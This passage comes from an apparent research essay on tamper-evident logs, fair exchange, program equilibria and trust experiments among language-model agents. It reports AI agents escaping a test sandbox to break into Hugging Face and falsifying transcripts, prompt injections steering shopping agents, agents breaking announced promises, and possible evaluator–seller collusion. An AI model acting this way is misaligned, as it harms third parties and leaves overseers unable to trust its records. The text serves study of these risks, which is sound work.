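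The log keeps growing, so an auditor must also check that each new root covers the old entries unchanged. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is made by hashing the old root together with a hash covering entries five to eight. The logger supplies the hash for entries five to eight, and the auditor checks that hashing the old root with it gives the new root. If the logger had altered or removed any of the first four entries, it could not feasibly find a hash that passed this check. Logs of other lengths can need more hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21.

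Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log that provides both kinds of proof. They estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million, whereas their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype could log 1,750 events per second on one processor core.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest seller could keep two logs, one that includes a failed job and one that omits it, and show the first to the affected buyer and the second to everybody else. The buyer and the others would all receive valid proofs, because they would check them against different roots. They can discover the deception by comparing roots. If the seller has signed two different roots for logs of the same length, the signatures prove its dishonesty. If the lengths differ, they can demand a proof that the longer log extends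 the shorter one.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients pass every signed root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposed linking the histories of services that do not trust one another. A service that rewrote its own past would then contradict records held by the others.

The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that sign certificates tying a public key to a website's name. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, and someone used the certificate to spy on users in Iran. Engineers at Google responded by designing public Merkle-tree logs of certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise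 to add it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises.

In September 2015, Google found in the public logs that the security company Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and a second audit by Symantec found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. The logs let an outsider show that the company's first account was incomplete.

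The logs expose a false certificate only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until others pointed them out in September 2025.

A failed proof does not show intent either. In 2021 a single bit changed in a certificate log called Yeti 2022, probably through a hardware error. One entry no longer matched the root that the operator had signed, so the operator had to stop adding certificates.

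### Receipts and fair exchange

A log's proofs cannot reveal an event that nobody entered, but other parties' records may. Suppose a seller signs a receipt for each order, stating the order's position in the seller's log. If the seller later leaves the order out of the log, the buyer can produce the receipt. The promises that certificate logs return work this way. Receipts do not help if the buyer and seller agree to hide a deal.

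The seller also wants a receipt for the work it delivers. If it delivers first, the buyer can read the report and refuse to sign, but if the buyer signs first, the seller can keep the receipt and send nothing. A strongly fair exchange guarantees that either both parties get what they were promised or neither gets anything useful. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner argued that no protocol can guarantee this without a trusted third party. They showed that such a protocol could be used to make two computers reach agreement even though one may stop responding, which was known to be impossible.

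In 1997 N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed "optimistic" protocols, which involve the third party only when something goes wrong. A simple version for the prepaid job has three steps.

1. The seller encrypts the report so that only the third party can decrypt it, and sends it to the buyer.
2. The buyer returns a signed receipt for the encrypted file.
3. The seller sends the readable report.

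If the seller skips the last step, the buyer takes the encrypted report and the signed receipt to the third party, which decrypts the report for the buyer and forwards the receipt to the seller. A buyer that refuses to sign the receipt has only a report it cannot read. In an atomic swap, the blockchains act as the third party.

### PeerReview

In 2007 Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published PeerReview, a system in which computers on a network audit one another. Each computer records its messages in a hash chain and attaches a signed link to every message it sends. The recipients pass these links on to the sender's witnesses, a group of other computers. The witnesses fetch the sender's log and check it against the links, which exposes deleted entries and conflicting versions of the log. They then run a correct copy of the sender's software on the inputs in the log and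 compare the results with the messages the sender sent.

If the results differ, the witnesses have proof of a fault that anyone can check. If a computer does not respond, the witnesses can only suspect a fault, because the network may be slow. The system needs at least one honest witness for every computer. If a fifth of the computers are dishonest and each computer has five randomly chosen witnesses, all five will be dishonest for about one computer in 3,000.

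Replay works only if the same inputs always give the same outputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and its answers can vary even with this randomness turned off. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with the randomness off and received 80 different answers. The number of other requests the server was handling changed the order of its calculations, and therefore its rounding errors. Rewriting parts of the software made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model down. A witness would also need the model's weights, which many companies keep secret, and the exact version that did the work, which the provider may have withdrawn.

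Even a perfect replay is less informative for a language model than for ordinary software. In PeerReview, the correct copy of the software defines what a computer should have done. Replaying a language model, like a proof of inference, shows only that the model gives this answer to this input, so the replay would match the log even if the input contained a prompt injection. Witnesses can still usefully replay the ordinary code around the model, such as a check on the agent's spending limit.

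### What agents should record

| Record | Dispute it can help to settle | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | What the parties agreed | Prices and business plans |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent did the work, and whether outside text misled it | Customers' data and passwords |
| Authority | Whether the principal allowed the agent to spend 100 | The principal's identity and budget |
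| Model version and system prompt | Which configuration did the work | Trade secrets |

*A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would require logs to include the time, the agent, any principal, the delegation chain, what the agent accessed, and the decision to allow or refuse access. The list omits the model version. The document recommends tamper-evident records in one passage and requires them in another. It is an internet draft that was due to expire in September 2026.

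King and colleagues also advise operators to record no more than they need and to limit how long they keep it. Deleting old records is difficult in a tamper-evident log because the log is designed to expose deletions. One solution is to put only salted hashes in the shared log and keep the messages privately. A party can then reveal a single message during a dispute, or erase a message and its salt without breaking the chain. The timing and number of entries may still reveal who does business with whom. Crosby and Wallach's solution lets a logger delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

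The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers of these systems, and organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not explicitly require tamper-evident logs. The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only buys translations would not normally count as high-risk.

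A log also has to distinguish between agents that run the same model. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information such as its history of incidents. If a credential also tied the instance to its principal, an injured party could find both the instance that acted and someone to hold responsible.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

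In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible for them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The table is based on OpenAI's later technical report.

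| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity in its own test environment |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that its agents had used for storage, and contacts Hugging Face |
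| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first inquiry to 16 July, based on a talk by the company. Both accounts agree on how the companies made the connection. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

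Hugging Face had detailed evidence of what the attackers did. The company later said it had recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over and matched them with its own logs (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). But the agents had used Hugging Face users' credentials that they found on the internet, so account names in the access records could point to uninvolved people. Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues proposed would have helped only if Hugging Face had refused access without them, and even then the agents might have stolen some.

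OpenAI's records also had weaknesses. Many agents had shared one credential for the internal software store through which they first reached the internet, so the credential did not identify which agent had acted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, and that some activity was missing from the data. A hash chain would not expose an entry that was already false when the logger received it.

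Both companies also had to interpret their records in time. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the software store during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised no need to stop it. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.

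The attribution depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to share what it found. An operator that wanted to hide its role could have kept quiet about the matching credentials, leaving Hugging Face with only the server name to follow up. Identifying OpenAI as the operator also did not settle how it should be held responsible. Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

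## Lasting commitment by agents that can be changed, copied or replaced

A lasting commitment still binds an agent when the agent would prefer to drop it. A log can show that a seller broke its promise, but by then the seller may have rewritten its own code or handed its business to a new agent.

An agent that only intends to deliver may change its mind. If it must pay a penalty for breaking its promise, it will keep the promise only while the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose the seller in the prepaid job posts a deposit of 60, and the cost of the work then rises from 60 to 130. The seller would now save 130 by breaking its promise and lose only the deposit, so the deposit no longer binds it. An agent that cannot break its promise, for instance because its program has no way to keep the money without delivering, will deliver as long as nobody changes the program. But it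 would deliver even if the cost rose to 200, when both sides would do better to cancel because the work is worth only 140 to the buyer.

Schelling gave an example in which the weaker party most needs the power to bind himself. A kidnapper has second thoughts and would release his victim if he could be sure the victim would not identify him. The victim promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, so that the kidnapper can expose him if he talks.

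### Bargains that fail because power will shift

War is costly, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. One reason is that each side can gain by misrepresenting its strength. Another is what he calls a commitment problem, in which the two sides cannot reach a bargain that both prefer, because one of them would later have an incentive to break it.

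Suppose two states divide an income of 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on. One state is declining, so it has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining state and 30 to the rising one. Both would be better off if the declining state received 100 this year and 60 next year. But that would leave the rising state with 40 next year, when it could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting. It would then concede at most 40, so the declining state can count on at most 140 in total. That is less than the 150 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

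Fearon argues that preventive wars like this one result from the inability to commit rather than from the shift in power itself. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in wars that start because striking first is an advantage and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

Agents have the same problem when a deal changes what one side can do later. Suppose a buyer would save money by converting its records to a seller's format, but could not easily switch sellers afterwards. The seller could then raise its price from 100 to 139. A buyer that foresees this may refuse to convert, even though both sides would gain if the seller could commit to its old price.

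### Programs that read each other

Commitment is easiest when both agents are fixed programs that can read each other's code. Suppose the buyer and seller in the prepaid job must act at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. The table gives the buyer's net result first.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 40, 40 | −100, 100 |
| Buyer does not pay | 140, −60 | 0, 0 |

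Each side does better by withholding its part, whatever the other side does, so neither does its part. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which doing one's part is "cooperating" and withholding it is "defecting".

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. Each player earns 40. A player that submitted anything else would face defection and earn at most 0. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the same program to two earlier researchers, Howard and McAfee.

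Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this result. Readable code therefore makes honest trade possible but does not determine how the players share the gains. In the prepaid job, where each player's minimum is 0, they could also settle on programs under which the buyer always pays and the seller delivers only 80% of the time, which earns the seller 52 and the buyer 12.

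The exact-copy test is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment. Barasz and colleagues compare the interactions in a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Programmers could add a list of approved programs, but they would have to decide in advance which ones to trust.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule.

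The logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem settles the question for two FairBots. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" can also prove A.

1. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
2. The programs' code shows that if A is provable, B is true, and that if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 2 both are true.
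4. The proof system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Suppose the system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then A is true". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of A, so A is true by the first assumption. This argument shows that if L is provable, then A is true, which is L itself. The system has therefore proved L, and A follows.

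FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof before it cooperates, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

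A real program can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) shows that such programs can still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives a surprising example. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect seems friendlier than FairBot, but two such programs both defect if they can search far enough, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to settle what happens when this program meets a length-limited FairBot. The first program cooperates and FairBot defects.

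Searching for proofs is also impractical for most agents. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that, with a small probability *ε*, cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both players use this program with *ε* at 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players always cooperate.

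A seller that never delivers is now paid 5% of the time, so it earns 5 on average instead of 40. Delivering is the seller's best choice if *ε* is at most 0.4, and paying is the buyer's best choice if *ε* is at most about 0.29. For the seller, 1 − *ε* must therefore be at least 0.6, the same threshold as for the discount factor in the repeated job. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round.

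*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that this program and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. But with three players, each simulation can start nearly two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations can go.

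### When the code can change

All these programs depend on the code a player reads being the code that will act. Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which both players can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if neither player randomises over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without readable code. In the simultaneous version of the prepaid job, the only stable outcome is therefore no payment and no delivery.

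A selling agent that can edit itself could delete the rule that makes it deliver. If it has locked a deposit in a contract outside itself, it still loses that money when it fails to deliver, but only if the contract can detect the breach. Repeated attestation can reveal the edit itself. If the buyer pays in ten instalments of 10 and asks for a new attestation before each one, a seller that changes its code just after an attestation can take only 10. These checks do not protect secrets, because the buyer cannot take back information that the seller has already read.

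The parties could use code that nobody can change, but then nobody could correct it. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with blockchains.

Even if an agent cannot edit itself, its principal can usually update or overrule it. The principal can give up some of this power by using a threshold key, which works only if enough of its holders cooperate. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to use it. The line 7 + 3*x* equals 7 at *x* = 0, and each holder receives one of its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the key, while a single point is compatible with any key. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, and they can let the holders sign a message without reassembling the key.

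The principal, the buyer and an auditor could each hold a share of the key that authorises updates, so that the principal could not remove a promise alone and the buyer could not block a security fix alone. The principal could still win over the auditor or switch off the machine.

The principal remains legally liable however the agent is changed. Schelling pointed out that the right to be sued is valuable to a company, because without it nobody could rely on the company's promises. A court-ordered refund of the 100, like a platform refund charged to the seller, deters cheating if the buyer has at least a 60% chance of winning and collecting. That chance may be far lower if the principal is abroad or has no assets.

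An agent can also keep its own promise while a successor does what it promised not to do. Suppose a seller promises never to resell a buyer's data, then passes the data to a new agent and shuts down, and the new agent resells it. A deposit helps only if the contract makes it forfeit for the successor's breaches too. Protected hardware could also release the old agent's data and keys only to a successor that attests that it runs approved code. But an improved version has a different hash, so unless someone approves each new version, this check rejects it just as the exact-copy test does.

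The old agent could instead demand a proof that its successor will keep the promise. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that an agent generally cannot prove that a successor with the same proof system will reach only true conclusions. It would have to prove "if A is provable, then A is true" for every statement A, and by Löb's theorem the system would then prove every statement, including false ones. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

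When an agent runs in many copies, one copy's promise may not bind the others, and punishing one copy may not deter the others. A copy that will shut down after one job has no future income to lose, so the threshold for the repeated job does not apply unless the copy cares about what its principal or the other copies earn. A copy that cares about the others may accept punishment for their benefit. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that, in the Hugging Face incident, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

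Penalties therefore have to fall on something the copies share, such as the principal's money, and the amount at stake must cover all of them cheating at once.

### The race to commit first

Agents that can make binding commitments may rush to commit before others do. Suppose a good is worth 140 to a buyer and costs a seller 60, and they would normally agree on a price of 100. If the buyer first commits to paying no more than 70, the seller does best to accept 70, which earns the seller 10 and the buyer 70. If the seller first commits to charging at least 130, the seller earns 70 and the buyer 10. If both make these commitments, they can't trade because no price satisfies both.

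The essay *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who judge actions only by their consequences will give in to any commitment they already know about. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before learning what the others have done. The order in which agents learn about one another matters, not clock time.

Suppose the buyer and seller each decide whether to commit without knowing what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with 75% probability. They fail to make a deal 56% of the time, and each earns 17.5 on average instead of 40.

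One response is for agents to be "updateless", choosing a policy before they learn about their opponents and sticking to it afterwards. An updateless seller might refuse any price below 90, so a buyer would gain nothing by committing to pay no more than 70. But *The Commitment Races problem* warns that agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, which would itself be a race. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that agents with different initial beliefs may choose incompatible policies, just as agents with different ideas of fairness may make incompatible demands.

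A waiting period before commitments take effect would let agents withdraw demands that clash, though each would still prefer the other to back down.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* looks for changes to bargaining that benefit everyone, whatever strategies they started with, without requiring them to agree on what is fair. The basic idea is to make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were as harmful as before. Suppose the buyer and seller agree to do a smaller job, earning 5 each, if their commitments clash. If each still commits 75% of the time, their average earnings rise from 17.5 to 20.3. But if they take the milder consequences into account, each will commit 86% of the time and earn only 14.3 on average. So they benefit only if they can also commit to bargaining as before.

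### Experiments with language models

Programs used to be poor at analysing one another. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but the top three played randomly without using it.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, so a program that started cheating in the eleventh round would have counted as cooperative. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that used random numbers.

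The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played ten matches against each other. Before each new match, the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, they used it much less and relied more on the history of play. This resembles ordinary reciprocity more than program equilibrium, and no program bound its author for more than one match.

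In a simulation of which agents spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive agents could become established in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

Glass replaced code with short strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one player could split 60 units of money equally with the other or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided which of the two that player's strategy required. Nine strategies played every pairing in both roles. The scoring gave less weight to each additional unit of money. Sharing only with those who would share back came first with 59.1 points, while always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models each agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

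When the winning strategy met itself, both sharing and taking were consistent with its rule, as with two FairBots. Claude chose sharing, but no theorem guarantees that choice, and Glass attributes it to the model applying the rules rather than to the strategy. The ranking also depends on which strategies take part, since no strategy does better than always taking if everyone else always takes.

Players in this experiment could not secretly depart from their strategies, because Claude made each decision from the same text it used to judge them. Outside the experiment, an operator could publish one strategy and run another, so agents would first need a way to make the published strategy binding.

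Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments, with simple programs instead of language models, and found that the programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. They warn that agents meant to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude. In the prepaid job, an evaluator and a seller that could read each other's code might settle on a program equilibrium in which the evaluator approves bad work and the seller shares the buyer's 100.

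## How language-model agents extend and withhold trust

A language model can decide whether to rely on another agent by reading whatever text its operator has given it. It doesn't need a trust formula, a deposit or access to the other agent's code. Since 2024, researchers have tested how models make this decision, mostly in games where the right choice depends on how the other agents behave.

### Measuring trust in a model

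Researchers have measured a model's trust by asking it to rate another agent, by counting how much money it sends the other agent, and by counting how often it pays to check the other agent's work. Ratings are the weakest evidence because a wrong rating has no consequences for the model, whereas an agent that sends money or skips a check does worse in the game if its partner lets it down. The money is only points, so even these measures show only how a model acts when it is told that money matters. None of the three measures reveals a model's inner states. A model might skip a check without anything like a feeling of confidence, and its written reasons may not describe the computation behind the choice.

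Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had models play the trust game of Berg and colleagues, in which one player sends money to a second, who may return some. To separate trust from generosity, they also ran a version in which the second player could not return anything. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 out of $10 in the ordinary game and $6.30 in the version without returns. People in an earlier study sent an average of $6.00 and $3.60. The prospect of a return accounted for $2.40 of what people sent but only $0.60 of what GPT-4 sent. On these figures, most of what GPT-4 sent looks like generosity, although Xie and colleagues conclude that its trust closely resembles human trust. They also found that models trusted humans more than other agents, and that instructions could lower a model's trust more easily than raise it.

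Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what models expect of strangers before seeing any evidence about them. They showed a model the results of five trust games and asked what fraction of the money the second player would return in the next game. They then generated five new results from its answer, showed the model only those, and repeated this 30 times. Because each round passes on only five results, the influence of the original results fades and the model's own expectation remains.

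People in trust games return 37% of the tripled money on average, slightly more than the third that a sender needs to break even. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-4.1 had expectations closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns. The models were only predicting, with no money of their own at risk, and the prompt did not mention AI agents, so a low expectation of human players doesn't show how a model would treat another agent.

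### Paying to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by counting checks in a game for four agents. To escape, the team needs a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle that only one agent can see. The others can see who has endorsed an answer to that puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

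- pass;
- pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a complete password.

If the password is right, all surviving agents escape and keep what remains of their four coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random.

Agents A, B and C ran the model being tested, while D followed a script that set when it would be wrong. The other agents had to infer D's mistakes from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death. Some models check more than others regardless of what their partners do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

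| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong in game 1 only | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
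| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini, which already checked little, cut back by about 40%, a drop that Chen calls statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. These counts include checks on every teammate, and two of an agent's three teammates were copies of its own model, so the drop reflects confidence in the whole team, not just in D.

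After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, while the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the team. Chen describes this as renewed suspicion of everyone, but the table supports that description only for Opus. Sonnet checked no more often than when D was always right. But when D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.2 to 2.9 per game and Opus's from 1.3 to 2.5.

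The timing of failures also affected whom the models checked. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases. The beta reputation system would count two failures either way, and with a forgetting factor it would give a failure in game 5 more weight than one in game 2.

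Chen's explanation is that the agents carry a written summary from game to game, and two failures in a row are easily summarised as "D is unreliable". Two consecutive failures may also be easier to trace to D. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every version of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. Wrong passwords caused 32% of the deaths among agents running GPT-5.1 but only 1% among agents running Flash, where the other 99% happened because nobody volunteered. But the game favours trusting agents, because someone dies whenever the team hesitates, and D was right in at least eight of every eleven games. A game with a less reliable D and no penalty for delay might have favoured Flash.

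The samples were small, with five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each pattern of failures. All three companies have since released newer models.

### Taking another agent's word

An agent can't always check another's work before relying on it, and may have only the other agent's word. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a nonbinding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted.

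How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 62% of the time in one where someone must volunteer to take a loss for the group. Across games, the rate ranged from 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan.

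In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal that the others help pay for. Each diner earns 3 if they all order the cheap meal and 2 if they all order the expensive one. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62.

Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps to different views of what an announcement means. When the other agents announced the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, as though they were bound by what they had said, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama may instead order the cheap meal whatever it hears. In all-Llama groups, the agents nearly always announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. But this habit alone would not explain why the single Llama did even worse when it announced last.

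The agents also rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each round. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both at first announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other had risen from about 1.3 to about 4, although everyone still earned 2. The ratings reflected how well announcements predicted actions, not how much anyone benefited. A seller in the prepaid job that says it will keep the 100 and do nothing would deserve a high rating by that standard.

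Sellers can also mislead buyers' agents through their business descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or prompt injections telling the agent which business to choose.

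When a business tried to manipulate agents with tactics such as prompt injection, fake credentials and invented reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of these tactics, although a prompt injection that claimed an emergency had some success with Gemini. Prompt injection often diverted all payments to the manipulative business when the agents ran on GPT-4o or two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake credentials and invented reviews also won payments from the two small models. More generally, agents can too readily accept instructions from other agents.

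Even models that resisted manipulation strongly preferred early offers. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Sonnet 4.5's preference was among the strongest. Bansal and colleagues warn that this would lead businesses to compete on speed instead of quality. The businesses were identical in a related test of whether agents favoured those listed first. If they were also identical here, taking the first offer did the customer no harm, and the result doesn't show that agents would pass up a better one.

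Another test, which gave the agents more search results, provides stronger evidence of harm. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many results they received.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether agents can use what they learn about one another. Five agents negotiated five issues in a project, and a deal needed four votes. One agent, the saboteur, secretly wanted no deal. In every game, at least one possible deal was good enough for all four honest agents, who could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

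The same five agents played 20 games. After each game, they gave one another trust scores from 0 to 1 and carried only those scores into the next. They produced the scores with the beta reputation system, a fixed rubric or their own criteria. By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82% of assessments, whichever method they used. The beta system was never the best method for either of the two models studied most closely, but it was the most consistent.

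Giving agents these scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Some agents also received advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The table shows the results for groups with one honest agent that bargained hard and three that were more flexible, when the agents used their own criteria.

| What the agents received | Deals, Grok 4.1 Fast | Deals, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
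|---|---|---|
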